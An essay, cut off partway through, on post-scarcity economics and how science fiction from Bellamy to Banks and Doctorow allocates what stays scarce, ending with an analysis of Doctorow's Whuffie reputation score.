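# Post-Scarcity in Science Fiction and the Case for a Reputation Economy after Automation

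## What does post-scarcity mean?

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical condition in which most goods and services are free, or nearly free, to everyone and take little human labour to produce. Since at least 1930, economists and political radicals have debated, often under other names, whether it could come about, and science fiction writers have imagined whole societies based on it. The best known is probably the Culture, the moneyless interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels, which is run mostly by superintelligent machines.

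Some things stay scarce even in a post-scarcity world. A theatre has only one front row, and a popular singer has only so many free evenings. Where nobody pays, people need another rule for allocating them. In Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), that rule is a constantly updated reputation score called Whuffie. Taken as a forecast, the premise is that machines will one day produce so much that esteem replaces money. Judging this forecast requires care with the words "scarcity" and "abundance", which have looser meanings in conversation than in economics.

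### Scarcity, and what it would mean to be past it

In economics, scarcity is a relation between what people want and the means they have to get it, whereas in ordinary speech it means rarity. The standard statement comes from the British economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1932 defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Economists still use that definition more than any other, according to Howson's *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance* (2020). A school textbook, LibreTexts' *Scarcity Choice and Resources*, gives a plainer version, in which people's wants exceed what all the available resources can make at any given time. Every choice therefore means giving up an alternative, and economists call that alternative the opportunity cost.

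On Robbins's definition, scarcity can exist even when nothing costs money. If a free concert and a free dinner with friends both start at eight, anyone who goes to the concert misses the dinner. Robbins meant his definition to cover such cases. As Claassen (2009) explains in *Scarcity*, people can lack the means to meet a need for beauty or religious inspiration, just as they can lack the means to meet a need for bread. On this definition, scarcity lasts as long as people have limited time and more than one thing they would like to do with it.

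Some people nevertheless use "post-scarcity" to mean the complete end of scarcity. Konjic (2021), in *Exploration of post-scarcity economies in science fiction*, borrows a scale on which post-scarcity is the final step, where every want and need is met. An advocate whose interview appears on P2P Foundation's *Post-Scarcity* page goes further and promises a world with no limits and nothing to ration. Such a world is impossible if Robbins was right that people's time is limited.

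Most careful users of the word mean something more modest. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, Murray Bookchin (1971), an American anarchist who did much to popularize the term, described "a sufficiency in the means of life" without grinding daily toil, which included food, shelter, clothing and a broad range of luxuries. For Altarriba (2002), in *Post-scarcity Economies and the societies that result*, a discussion thread among science fiction readers, the test was whether supply exceeds demand by so much that it is infinite "as a practical matter". Tap water in a rich city is an example, because the supply is finite and costs money to provide, but people don't keep track of how much they drink.

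The question of a reputation economy arises only if post-scarcity is meant in the modest sense, because if nothing were scarce, reputation would have nothing to allocate. Residual scarcity is the scarcity of things machines cannot multiply, such as a particular place, a live event, a person's attention or a position of authority. Every argument about a reputation economy is about how to allocate these things.

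Human wants complicate the definition of post-scarcity. Standard economic theory assumes that people always prefer more to less, which would mean that supply never catches up. Claassen contrasts this with the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's account of hunter-gatherers, who worked little, wanted little and seldom felt short of anything except in bad spells such as droughts. Wants may grow because production grows. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that firms have to create new wants, largely through advertising, to sell their rising output. Friedrich Hayek replied that people also learn from society to want literature and art, that nobody thinks less of those wants for that reason, and that sellers are only one influence among many. Galbraith and Hayek could both be right about how wants form, and what counts as enough may still change as machines improve.

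### Output and access

Automated abundance means that machines make a great deal with little human work, whoever owns them. Post-scarcity also requires that people have access to what the machines make. A country with fully automated factories could still have hungry citizens if a few owners kept the proceeds and everyone else had lost the wages that paid for their food.

In *The Triple Revolution*, a group of 26 American and European intellectuals, including the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling, argued that "cybernation", their word for computers joined to self-regulating machinery, would bring almost unlimited productive capacity (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). The committee warned that because people got their right to consume through their jobs, workers replaced by machines would lose the income to buy what the machines made. Firms would then cut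 production for lack of customers, and more jobs would go. The committee concluded that the main economic problem was now how to distribute goods rather than how to produce more of them, and called for an adequate income for every family as a right.

Their evidence was that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while unemployment stayed at 5.5 per cent or above and some 38 million Americans lived in poverty. Their account of the 1960s held up badly, since American unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent by 1966. But their point about distribution would hold in any economy where machines did most of the work and wages were still the main source of income.

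The outcome of a more famous forecast partly bears this out. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in the advancing countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work. He wrote much more about how people would fill their leisure than about who would own the machines. The fifteen-hour week did not arrive. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012), working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that.

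### Two kinds of need, and goods that growth cannot supply

Keynes's essay also divides human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever the situation of those around them, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". This distinction matters more here than his arithmetic. A winter coat meets the absolute need to keep warm whatever the neighbours are wearing, but no quantity of coats can satisfy everyone's relative need to be the best-dressed person in the street.

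Keynes thought that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that their relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. When he said that "the economic problem may be solved", he meant the struggle for subsistence. For Robbins, writing two years later, the economic problem was choosing between ends, which people would still have to do however many goods they had, so the two men were not really contradicting each other.

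In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch separated a "material" economy, whose output can grow indefinitely as productivity rises, from a "positional" one. The positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are, in a definition that *Note Biografiche* reproduces, either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or liable to crowding as more people use them. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a critical essay on the book, illustrates the difference with a car in every garage, which Americans might well manage, and a holiday home in the Hamptons for every family, which they cannot. Hirsch concluded that as people get richer, more of them can afford to compete for the same few houses, which makes the houses harder to get.

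Keynes's relative needs differ from Hirsch's positional goods because Keynes sorted needs by motive, while Hirsch sorted goods by whether anyone can make more of them. A person may want a flat overlooking Sydney Harbour only for the view, with no wish to outdo anybody, and there will still be too few such flats. Even if nobody cared about outdoing others, a society would therefore need some way of deciding who lives where.

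The 2016 essay objects that Hirsch made his category far too broad, and takes college education as the example. Hirsch had treated it as a race, in which more graduates simply led employers to ask for degrees where a school certificate used to be enough. But education also teaches people things. Hirsch's son Donald, in reflections that form part of *Note Biografiche*, concedes that if a whole workforce produces more when it knows more, education is not purely positional, even if it still sorts people for the best jobs. He adds that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put its course materials online for anyone to use, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. The materials had become free to copy, but places at MIT were as scarce as before.

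The objection is fair, and a narrower definition of "positional good" answers it. A positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it or none, such as first place in a race or the most exclusive address. The harbour flat, wanted for the water, is scarce but not positional. Both kinds of good are part of residual scarcity.

### Esteem, gifts and money

Status is a person's rank by how much others respect and defer to them. Reputation is what others believe about a person based on past conduct, whether or not anyone records it as a score. The two often go together, but not always. A newly appointed judge has high status before anyone knows how she will rule, while a plumber may have an excellent reputation across a whole town and no particular rank in it. One person can rise in status only if someone else drops, but reputation need not be relative in this way, because a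 town can have any number of plumbers whom people rightly trust.

A reputation economy allocates scarce goods and opportunities by reputation rather than payment. An online shop with star ratings doesn't qualify, because good ratings bring a seller more customers but the customers still pay. A gift economy is also different. In a gift economy, people give things without payment or an agreed return, as when neighbours leave surplus vegetables on each other's doorsteps. Generosity may well raise a neighbour's standing, but nobody has to show a good reputation to take the vegetables.

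Money does three things. As a unit of account, it lets people compare different goods, such as haircuts and loaves of bread, on one scale. As a medium of exchange, it lets a barber buy bread from a baker who doesn't need a haircut. As a store of value, it lets either of them put off spending until next year. If bread and haircuts were free, nobody would need prices to compare them, money to buy them or savings to make sure of having them later. The harbour flat would still be scarce, and a price is one way to decide who gets it. Other ways include a queue, a lottery, a committee, inheritance or a score.

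### From the radicals to the science fiction readers

The origin of the word is uncertain. The P2P Foundation page credits the American economist Louis Kelso with coining "post-scarcity economy" in the 1950s, but it cites no text by Kelso, and the claim may be wrong. The 1964 committee wrote of an "economy of abundance". Bookchin called an essay of December 1968 "Post-Scarcity Anarchism" and used the title again for his 1971 book. By then the word was in some use among American radicals, since Bookchin complained in a footnote that the activist Tom Hayden, who had signed the 1964 statement, was misusing it to warn young people against "post-scarcity hedonism". Bookchin thought the word had to include both plentiful goods and the kind of life they made possible, which in his view meant a society without private property, classes or a state.

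Science fiction readers kept the idea of machine-made abundance but dropped most of the politics that came with it. Stories of limitless production were already old in the genre. *Economics in science fiction* (Stoddard, 2024) traces them back to Hugo Gernsback, who founded the first science fiction magazine and used it to promote technocracy, a scheme for letting technical experts run the economy. By January 2002, a year before Doctorow's novel came out, "post-scarcity economy" was a familiar enough label that Altarriba could open the online thread by listing three fictional examples, including the Culture.

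The replies contain most of the later argument in brief. The writer Charlie Stross proposed a "law" that people in any post-scarcity economy will redefine scarcity so that somebody is poor, because those at the centre of a community want to set themselves apart from those at the edge. James Bodi, another reader, wondered whether rank would then depend on things other than wealth, such as special knowledge, an honours system or an earned reputation, and added that desirable living space would always be scarce. Altarriba doubted that human nature was so fixed, and thought that someone who lacks nothing material but is left off the guest list still lives in post-scarcity.

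Doctorow's premise goes a step beyond Bodi's guess, because it makes reputation the means of getting things as well as a mark of rank. Laid out in full, the claim is a chain with five links:

1. Machines make nearly everything.
2. Everyone can have what the machines make.
3. Money loses its purpose.
4. People still compete for esteem.
5. Esteem becomes the way people share out whatever is still scarce.

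No link in the chain guarantees the next. Bodi himself expected it to fail at the second link, because some group would seize the technology and keep necessities from ever being entirely free. A person could also accept the first four links and reject the last, since people might compete fiercely for one another's good opinion and still allot harbour flats by lottery.

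## How do stories without a reputation score share out what is still scarce?

Most writers who have imagined machine-made plenty never gave their characters a reputation score. The characters still want things that machines cannot supply, and the stories distribute these through prices, committees, slave owners, examiners or thinking machines. Esteem usually plays some part, but rarely the one it plays in Doctorow's novel.

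### An equal income and a red ribbon

In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation owns all industry. Goods are plentiful less because of machines than because the nation no longer wastes effort on rival shops, advertising and idle factories. Everyone works in an "industrial army" until the age of 45, and everyone receives the same yearly credit to spend in the public stores.

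A wage gives a worker both a claim on goods and a reason to work hard. Bellamy separates the two by giving everyone equal credit and using honours to encourage hard work. Supervisors regrade workers regularly, newspapers print the results, and each worker wears a small iron, silver or gilt badge. The highest honour is a red ribbon, which the public awards by vote to great authors, artists, engineers, doctors and inventors. Only a limited number of people may wear it at one time, which makes it a positional good in the strict sense.

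The ribbon doesn't get its wearer a better house, though. The nation charges more rent for a larger house or a finer position, and a family that chooses one pays out of the same credit as everybody else and has less left for clothes. Bellamy applies this rule to anything in short supply. In 1887 high prices kept scarce things for the rich, but when all incomes are equal, scarce things go to the people who want them most. This is a serious rival to a reputation score, because it can allocate harbour flats without anyone judging anyone else's merits.

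Esteem does bring some practical advantages in Bellamy's Boston. Workers in the top grade get first choice of the tasks within their trade, and an author whose books sell well earns time off from the industrial army. Bellamy did not rely on honours alone to make people work, and anyone who is fit to work but refuses is put in solitary confinement on bread and water.

### The duty to consume

Frederik Pohl reversed the problem in "The Midas Plague" (1954), in which robots make so much that the government forces people to consume it. The poor struggle to use up their mansions, luxury cars and enormous meals, while the well-off may live in one-room houses, according to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018). The hero, Morey Fry, works one day a week because consuming takes up the rest of his time. According to EBSCO, the penalty for missing the quota is more ration stamps.

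In Morey's world, free time, an uncluttered room and permission to leave things alone are still scarce, and the authorities hand them out by social class. The critic M.J. Ryder writes in Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) that the only freedom left is the freedom not to consume, and that only the very rich have it. Morey becomes a hero by setting his robots to wear things out for him.

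A government in this position could simply run the factories more slowly, so the story makes better sense as a satire on advertising, a trade in which Pohl had worked. But his characters also rank one another by whatever is hard to get, even an empty room, and that behaviour doesn't depend on the silly premise. Pohl had this idea nearly half a century before Stross proposed his "law" that people will always redefine scarcity so that somebody is poor.

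### What a copying machine cannot copy

The duplicator in George O. Smith's *Pandora's Millions* (1945) can copy any object, including banknotes and other duplicators. A month after the factories adopt it, industry stops because nobody can sell anything and no wage is worth earning. Towns on Mars lose electricity when the power station attendants walk out. Keg Johnson, a shipping magnate who foresaw the crash, has already sold his spaceline and bought Fabriville, a factory village where people trade services, the one thing the machine cannot make.

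Services are hard to trade. A board spends several hours a day working out how many hours of gardening equal a gallstone operation, and what a doctor should do once he has seventeen gardeners and nine chauffeurs. Johnson washes cars in exchange for his own appendix operation, and complains that the surgeon would get the same credit for operating on the cat. With money, the surgeon could charge what the work was worth and spend his earnings on something other than gardeners. Engineers eventually make identium, an alloy that explodes inside a duplicator. The government issues money made of it, and Johnson immediately asks his wife to buy back his spaceline.

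Smith accepts that abundance will change what people admire. Johnson's wife, whose maid now wears a diamond tiara to dust the house, decides that people can be snobbish only about inventiveness, talent or uniqueness. But people can't pay a surgeon with admiration, so the characters compete for esteem and still want money.

Smith describes the problem better than he solves it. His engineers' space station keeps paying salaries throughout the crisis because a closed community of three thousand people can control its own accounts. Money can be an entry in a trusted ledger, which requires no uncopiable metal. The case for money also rests on Johnson's list of jobs that no machine can do, which includes cleaning a house, writing books and music, and treating a burst appendix. Machines already write books and music, and the more of the list they take over, the less people would have left to trade.

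In Ralph Williams's "Business as Usual, During Alterations" (1958), which starts from the same machine, a department store survives by selling things that are still scarce, as Stoddard recounts. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Economics*, civilization collapses in Smith's story but holds together in Williams's.

Service is still scarce in Damon Knight's *A for Anything* (1959), as it is in Smith, but people are forced to provide it. A scientist invents the Gismo, which copies anything, including itself and eventually people, and expects it to solve all of humanity's problems, according to Spacebeer's *A for Anything (1959)* (2009). Some generations later, an aristocracy controls the machines and rules everyone else, according to BigEnk's *A for Anything* (2025). The aristocrats' wealth consists of slaves.

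Knight's argument is grim and fairly tight. When goods are free, wages can't attract a cook or a guard, so anyone who wants servants must persuade or force them. Force works for whoever controls the machines, and a lord who can copy people can turn one obedient servant into a hundred. Smith's Johnson is in a similar position when a mob of ten thousand arrives at his fence, mostly people too poor to have bought a duplicator before the crash. He has the guns and the duplicators, but he chooses to offer them a bargain. Knight's world has automated abundance without post-scarcity, which is what Bodi feared in the 2002 online thread.

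### Star Trek and the captain's chair

*Star Trek*, the television series that Gene Roddenberry created in 1966, has a more benign copying machine. In the later series, the replicator makes meals and most objects on request. The Federation, the union of planets that includes Earth, has officially given up money. But according to Economic Science Fiction, characters still refer to rents, remittances, compensation and credits, and in "The Apple" (1967) Captain Kirk asks Mr Spock whether he knows how much Starfleet has invested in him. Traders outside the Federation use latinum, which replicators cannot copy, so it serves the same purpose as Smith's identium.

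The *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* episode "In the Cards" (1997) is about the awkwardness of wanting a unique object without having any money. Jake Sisko wants to buy his father an antique baseball card at an auction, but humans no longer use currency, so he persuades a friend from another species to bid with the friend's savings. Somebody outbids them, and the two boys do chores all over the space station to collect the things that the card's new owner will take in exchange.

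In *Trekonomics* (2016), Manu Saadia argues that people in the Federation work for esteem instead of pay. Replicators have made possessions useless as a mark of success, so ambitious people compete for reputation, and the great prizes are positions such as starship captain.

This explains motive well, but not who becomes captain. Admirals choose the captains, and Starfleet Academy picks its students by examination. Wesley Crusher, a gifted teenager in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, fails to get in at his first attempt because four candidates are competing for one place. Captain Picard's family vineyard in France, which no replicator could supply, is inherited. A good reputation may sway an admiral, as it sways any employer, but the authority to decide comes from the admiral's office.

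### The Culture

Iain M. Banks gave the fullest answer, and several technology leaders have since taken his Culture as a model. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes about thirty trillion people living on the output of automated factories run by computers too simple to suffer. Each citizen carries a terminal for placing orders with the Minds, according to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*. Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive and morally better than a market if the mass of citizens helped set its goals, which he thought had never happened in real planned economies.

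Banks also shortened the list of scarce things. Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, giant rings that spin to produce gravity. By his figures, the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface, for a total of thirty thousand times as much room. Anyone who wants a house by the sea can have one, though a flat on a particular harbour can still be scarce.

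Custom also limits demand. By convention each person bears one child, an aircraft may stay in use for generations, and most people think it wasteful to own a starship. Stoddard sees this restraint as a sign that the Culture has not ended scarcity. On this view, its citizens are cherished pets who have learned not to want too much, and a population that truly lacked nothing would grow explosively. Banks partly concedes the comparison to pets when he describes the status of humans aboard starships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The claim about population growth is less convincing, since rich people on Earth could afford many more children than they have.

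As for authority, anyone in the Culture can call a ballot, everyone the question affects has one vote, and machines carry out the result. Humans serve mostly as go-betweens, usually by rota. One of the few rules the Culture applies strictly is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have, which would disqualify most people who build a reputation to win office.

The Culture does use reputation as a punishment. It has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not speaking to an offender, not inviting him to parties and publishing sarcastic anonymous articles about him. The Culture assigns a murderer a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for life to prevent another killing. But a disgraced citizen still eats, travels and lives as well as anyone else.

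Banks doubted that his characters would even compete for admiration. He told Roberts (2014) in a 2010 interview that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it and not to impress their peers or possible lovers, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better. But Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is famous for his skill at board games and cares so much about his reputation that a drone can blackmail him over a moment of cheating. The drone wants to rejoin Special Circumstances, the secret service within Contact, which is the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilizations.

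A place in Contact is one of the few things a citizen of the Culture cannot order, because Contact chooses its own recruits. It is also one of the few jobs that clearly matter, so ambitious people in the novels compete for it. Banks did write about a people who live by esteem, the Dwellers of *The Algebraist*, but he set them outside the Culture.

### Tickets for a concert

In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's Minds cannot fix a shortage of places at the premiere of a new symphony by Ziller, a great composer in exile from another civilization. Anyone can listen from home, but only a limited number of people can attend in person.

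Economic Science Fiction reproduces a passage in which people start by trading favours for concert tickets. They invite people they can't stand to dinner, agree to go camping with them, sleep with them, and even agree to pregnancies. Each deal works only if the ticket holder wants something the music lover can offer. The traders then develop "a form of liquidity regarding future considerations that sounds remarkably like money". Liquidity is how easily an owner can exchange one thing for another. Suppose a music lover gets a ticket by promising a favour next year. If the recipient can trade that promise to someone else for a week's sailing, the promise has become a medium of exchange, and it also stores value until next year.

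Economic Science Fiction describes the episode as "a failure to fully erase money" from the Culture. That goes a little far, since the new money buys almost nothing anybody needs and would probably become useless after the concert. Banks was also joking, and he could make his characters do whatever he liked. Still, the steps from favours to promises to something like money are plausible, and they make it harder to argue that esteem would replace money. Nobody in the passage proposes giving the seats to the most admired citizens. Reputation matters only indirectly, because the value of a promised favour depends on how much people trust whoever promised it.

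### Is there enough to do?

In *Why the Culture Wins*, the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath thinks that the Culture is short of something harder to supply than concert seats. He observes that the customs of most societies help them to feed, defend and reproduce themselves, which is why a society under constant threat admires soldiers. If technology did all this, customs could be anything, and the catchiest cultures would spread.

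Heath then makes a similar argument about individuals. Most people get their main sense of achievement from work. In the Culture all work is a hobby, and Heath argues that a hobby cannot give meaning to a life because the hobbyist could stop at any time and it would make no difference. Citizens can also choose their sex, appearance, skills and lifespan, so they lack the constraints that give people elsewhere a reason to choose one path over another. Their only remedy is Contact, whose good works among less fortunate civilizations let them feel useful. Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself, by turning every society it meets into another copy.

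Banks conceded part of this in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), where he wrote that the urge not to feel useless was the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within. In the interview with Roberts, he also compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking a basket of bread round the village, but added that the Culture, unlike the lady, had not helped to cause the poverty.

Banks would not have accepted the charge that the Culture makes copies of itself. His 1994 essay describes Contact as helping other civilizations develop their own potential, without draining away their best people or turning them into miniature Cultures. A commenter on MetaFilter's *Trying to defeat the Culture* (2018) also objects that Contact's aim is to reduce suffering, and that the Culture hardly cares who joins it. Banks's own account does not quite settle the matter, since a character in his *Use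 of Weapons* (1990) suspects the Culture of wanting everyone to be like it. But as one reader commented beneath Heath's essay, every society tries to pass on its ways, so this is hardly a special consequence of living without work.

The claim about hobbies matters more, because it would apply to any society without jobs, and it looks doubtful. Heath treats what is optional as if it made no difference. Visiting a sick friend is optional and unpaid, but it may matter a great deal to the friend. A band that loses its drummer has a problem even if nobody would ever pay to hear it. Heath could reply that in the Culture a Mind would be better company and a better drummer, but that would settle the matter only if the friend and the band had no preference for the person they know.

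Contact is a very small part of the Culture, so nearly all of the Culture's thirty trillion people must either feel useful through Contact's work, as Banks supposed, or find their purpose elsewhere. But if Heath is even partly right, being needed remains scarce when machines do the work, and a reputation score could not distribute it, because a person can be widely admired without anyone depending on her.

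### No money and no plenty

Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) takes away money without adding abundance. Its anarchists live on Anarres, a dry moon where, as Stoddard describes, nobody owns anything, a central body allocates goods, and "propertarian" is an insult. They eat in common refectories, and a central office offers them jobs they are free to refuse. They are poor, and at one point they go through a famine. Ramírez, in *From Anti-Abundance to Anti-Anti-Abundance*, reads scarcity in Le Guin's fiction of the period as a criticism of affluent America.

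Nobody on Anarres is supposed to have power over anybody else, but the physicist Shevek can get his work printed only through Sabul, a senior colleague who has influence with the press and insists on signing as co-author. Sabul later gets the institute to drop him. Shevek's friend Tirin writes a play that people dislike, receives a public reprimand and a series of bad postings, and ends up in an asylum. Reputation also brings small comforts. The institute's refectory serves dessert every night, unlike ordinary ones, and Shevek wonders whether scientists are better than other people.

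No law requires any of this. People are free to turn down a posting, but they dread what the neighbours will think, and another friend, Bedap, argues that public opinion has become a government that nobody will admit exists. Since nobody records anyone's standing, Shevek cannot look his up or dispute it. With money, an unpopular physicist could at least have paid a printer. Reputation can evidently become powerful without abundance if people have no other way of getting what they want.

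## How does Whuffie work, and what does Doctorow say is wrong with it?

On Le Guin's Anarres, reputation has great power but nobody keeps a record of it. In *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, Doctorow (2003) turns it into a number that anyone can look up. The novel is set in the Bitchun Society, a future society where free energy and machines that copy almost anything have ended scarcity. Hardly anyone has to work. Even death is only an inconvenience, because people regularly back up their minds, and a clinic can load the latest backup into a newly grown clone.

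The narrator, Julius, is over a hundred years old and lives at Walt Disney World in Florida. Shareholders no longer control the park. Volunteer groups called ad-hocs run its attractions, and most of the plot concerns a rivalry between two of them. Julius and his girlfriend Lil belong to the ad-hoc that looks after Liberty Square, including the Haunted Mansion, and they want to keep its rides close to their original form. Debra, who has spent ten years designing simulated rides in Beijing, leads a group that wants to replace the old rides.

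### How the score works

Nearly everyone in the Bitchun Society has an implant that connects the brain to the network and displays information in their field of vision. When Julius meets a stranger called Dan in a Toronto bar, he calls up Dan's Whuffie and has to enlarge the window to fit all the zeros. Dan is a missionary who persuades isolated communities to join the Bitchun Society, and whole villages greatly admire him. About ten years later, Dan arrives in Florida with a score near zero. Lil, who is 23 and has never lived without Whuffie, shakes his hand, then quietly wipes hers on her jeans.

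The implants also collect the opinions that make up the score. In a blog post about the book, Doctorow explained that the interface can tell how people feel about anything they have an opinion on, without asking them. He gave a reason for inventing such a device in a discussion of the novel, also titled *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, which Jon Lebkowsky (2003) hosted on the WELL, an online community. Doctorow said that people's answers to pollsters are unreliable because they hesitate between what they feel and what they believe they ought to feel.

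A person's Whuffie score depends on who is looking. Doctorow says in *Interview With Cory Doctorow and Richard Koman On O'Reilly* that Whuffie is "not a beauty contest", because it reflects the views of people like the viewer rather than those of the average person. Julius can call up a weighted score, which gives extra credit to the opinions of people he respects, and a "left-handed" score, which comes from people who share few of his opinions.

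Doctorow gives no formula for Whuffie, but a weighted average would behave roughly like it. Suppose Ana respects Ben nine times as much as she respects Carl, and Ben rates Dana at 8 out of 10 while Carl rates her at 2. Ana would see a score of 7.4 for Dana, because (9 × 8 + 1 × 2) ÷ 10 = 7.4. Somebody who respects Carl nine times as much as Ben would see 2.6 for Dana. A simple average would show everyone a 5.

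Left-handed Whuffie can make people take an opponent seriously. Julius checks the scores of Tim Fung, a programmer in Debra's group, and finds plenty of left-handed Whuffie, as he expected. But Tim's weighted score is also high, and it is higher than Julius's own, which means the people Julius most respects think better of Tim than of him. Julius begins to regret behaving badly in front of Tim.

People do not lose Whuffie by esteeming someone else. When villagers come to admire Dan, his score rises and theirs stay the same. Julius says he spent the Whuffie he earned from his symphonies and first three theses. He did so by drinking too much, hogging the library terminals and pestering his professors until they stopped respecting him. Unlike money, Whuffie spent this way does not go to anyone else.

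Whuffie matters in the Bitchun Society because everybody acts on it. Doctorow's favourite example is a restaurant. In the O'Reilly interview, a group announces that it runs the place. If customers sit where the group tells them to and eat what it brings, it does run the place, until somebody else makes the same claim and gets away with it. On the WELL, Doctorow added that the maître d' looks up a customer's Whuffie before deciding whether to seat them. A customer who thinks the maître d' is doing a poor job can start seating people himself, and the waiters will serve or ignore those tables depending on what they think of that customer.

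Whuffie therefore replaces ownership as well as payment, which is a much bigger change than replacing payment alone. In a money economy, an unpopular restaurateur with a lease can keep other people out, but under Whuffie the lease holds only as long as the neighbours think well of the leaseholder.

### Slashdot, filters and a lost company

The word came from Doctorow's high school in Toronto, where "whuffie points" meant brownie points. He told Lebkowsky's readers that a friend had traced it to the woofing noises on Arsenio Hall's late-night show.

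Doctorow gave slightly different accounts of where the idea came from. On the WELL he named collaborative filters, programs that find people with similar past choices to a user's and recommend what those people liked. Amazon's suggestions work this way, as did Ringo, an early music recommender at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also mentioned PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links that lead to it. In a 2010 interview with Gerry Canavan, who was teaching the novel at Duke University, Doctorow said he had based Whuffie more on karma, the running score that the technology news site Slashdot gave users for the quality of their comments. The accounts are broadly compatible, since Whuffie could combine a score attached to a person, like karma, with results that differ from user to user, like those of a collaborative filter.

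Doctorow had tried to build a filter of his own. In 1999 he co-founded the company OpenCola, whose software was meant to recommend anything with a web address, spreading the work across its users' computers. Then the American recording industry sued the file-sharing service Napster and named Napster's investors in the suit. According to the 2005 *Cory Doctorow Interview*, OpenCola's backers panicked, took control of the company and eventually sold it, and Doctorow was gradually squeezed out.

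On the WELL, Stross asked Doctorow how OpenCola had influenced his fiction. Doctorow replied that the company had taught him a lot about organizational politics, loyalty and betrayal. His novel is full of people who build something, lose control of it and blame one another, and OpenCola probably influenced that as much as it influenced the Whuffie scores.

### What everyone gets, and what Whuffie decides

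In the WELL discussion, Doctorow said that Whuffie allocates only things that are still scarce, such as attention and physical locations. Everything else is free, even to people with no Whuffie. Julius had none as a student, but he slept in a climate-controlled "coffin" on campus, used the network as much as he liked, and queued at public machines called makers for whatever he wanted to eat and drink. He reckons he lived in greater luxury than almost anyone in history. Many other people with low scores spent their days in the parks, reading, arguing and putting on plays.

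Coming back from the dead is free too. Someone shoots Julius dead early in the story, and four days later he is back at work in a new body. Even after Julius disgraces himself, the park's doctor offers him another clone within 48 hours.

Whuffie decides who gets a table in a restaurant, who gets into a popular concert, who has a pleasant place to live and who runs an attraction that millions of people love. Julius could not get a restaurant table until Dan took him to one. Living space is a problem in the Bitchun Society, because people go on having children and nobody has to die. Julius and his then wife had poor scores when they moved back from a space station, and the University of Toronto housed them ten storeys underground.

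People also do unpleasant work for esteem. The few dull jobs that machines have not taken over, such as tending bar and mopping toilets, earn so much Whuffie that the people who do them live very well in their time off. Missionaries like Dan are volunteers too, and Doctorow pointed out on the WELL that people choose the work because success brings so much admiration.

Doctorow is inconsistent about the guaranteed minimum. Early in the novel, Julius explains that a person with no Whuffie can eat, sleep, travel and use the network without trouble. But when his own Whuffie runs out, his handheld computer will not log on, and Lil offers to cover his network access and a motel room for a month. This may be a slip, but it points to a gap in the system. Volunteers run everything and can turn away anyone they dislike, and Doctorow never explains who would make them keep serving a man whom everybody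 hates.

### Julius hits bottom

Julius's troubles begin when he is murdered. An hour after the shooting, while his ad-hoc is worrying about him, Debra's group files a plan to rebuild the Hall of Presidents, a Liberty Square attraction that Lil looked after. The new version will replace the mechanical presidents with a device that loads their lives directly into visitors' minds. The park's steering committee loves the plan, and Julius becomes convinced that Debra had him killed to clear the way. His friends tell him that Debra's people all have alibis and have offered their memories as evidence.

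Julius's death at first earns him Whuffie out of sympathy. He starts to lose it the same day, when he insists on going to work although Dan and Lil want him to rest. His new implant malfunctions and eventually fails, and he quarrels with nearly everyone. One night he breaks into the Hall of Presidents and smashes Debra's equipment with a wrecking bar, leaving muddy footprints all the way back to his hotel.

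The ad-hoc agrees to keep the matter quiet, but the news is out by noon and several websites are soon attacking Julius. He asks the doctor for help with his damaged brain. The standard treatment is to load an old backup into a new clone, which would erase the past few months, including the time he has spent with Dan, who is planning to end his life. When Julius asks for another cure, the doctor replies that Julius hasn't "got the Whuffie to make it worth anyone's time to research" one.

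A week later he goes down to the hotel car park and finds his car gone. The stranger who took it had looked up his score, seen how low it was, and decided that other people could make more popular use of the car. The hotel has also given his room to someone else, so his key no longer opens the door. He can still ride the monorail, which does not require a Whuffie check, but the other passengers will not make room for him.

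His standing falls further when the Liberty Square ad-hoc expels him after another fight over the Mansion. The next morning, the hotel lift does not come when he presses the button. He walks into a lake and nearly drowns.

Julius's punishment comes from thousands of people who each make a small, reasonable decision not to be nice to him. No court sentences him, and he has nobody to appeal to. A vandal in a society with money might have paid a large fine or gone to prison, but he would have known what the penalty was and when it ended. The lift is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a score depends on who is looking. A maître d' respects some people more than others, so he can see a personal score, but a lift has no opinion of anyone and can only be using some general average.

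### Manufactured admiration

Because the implants read what people feel, nobody can gain Whuffie through faked approval. The characters instead work hard to arrange events that other people will sincerely admire.

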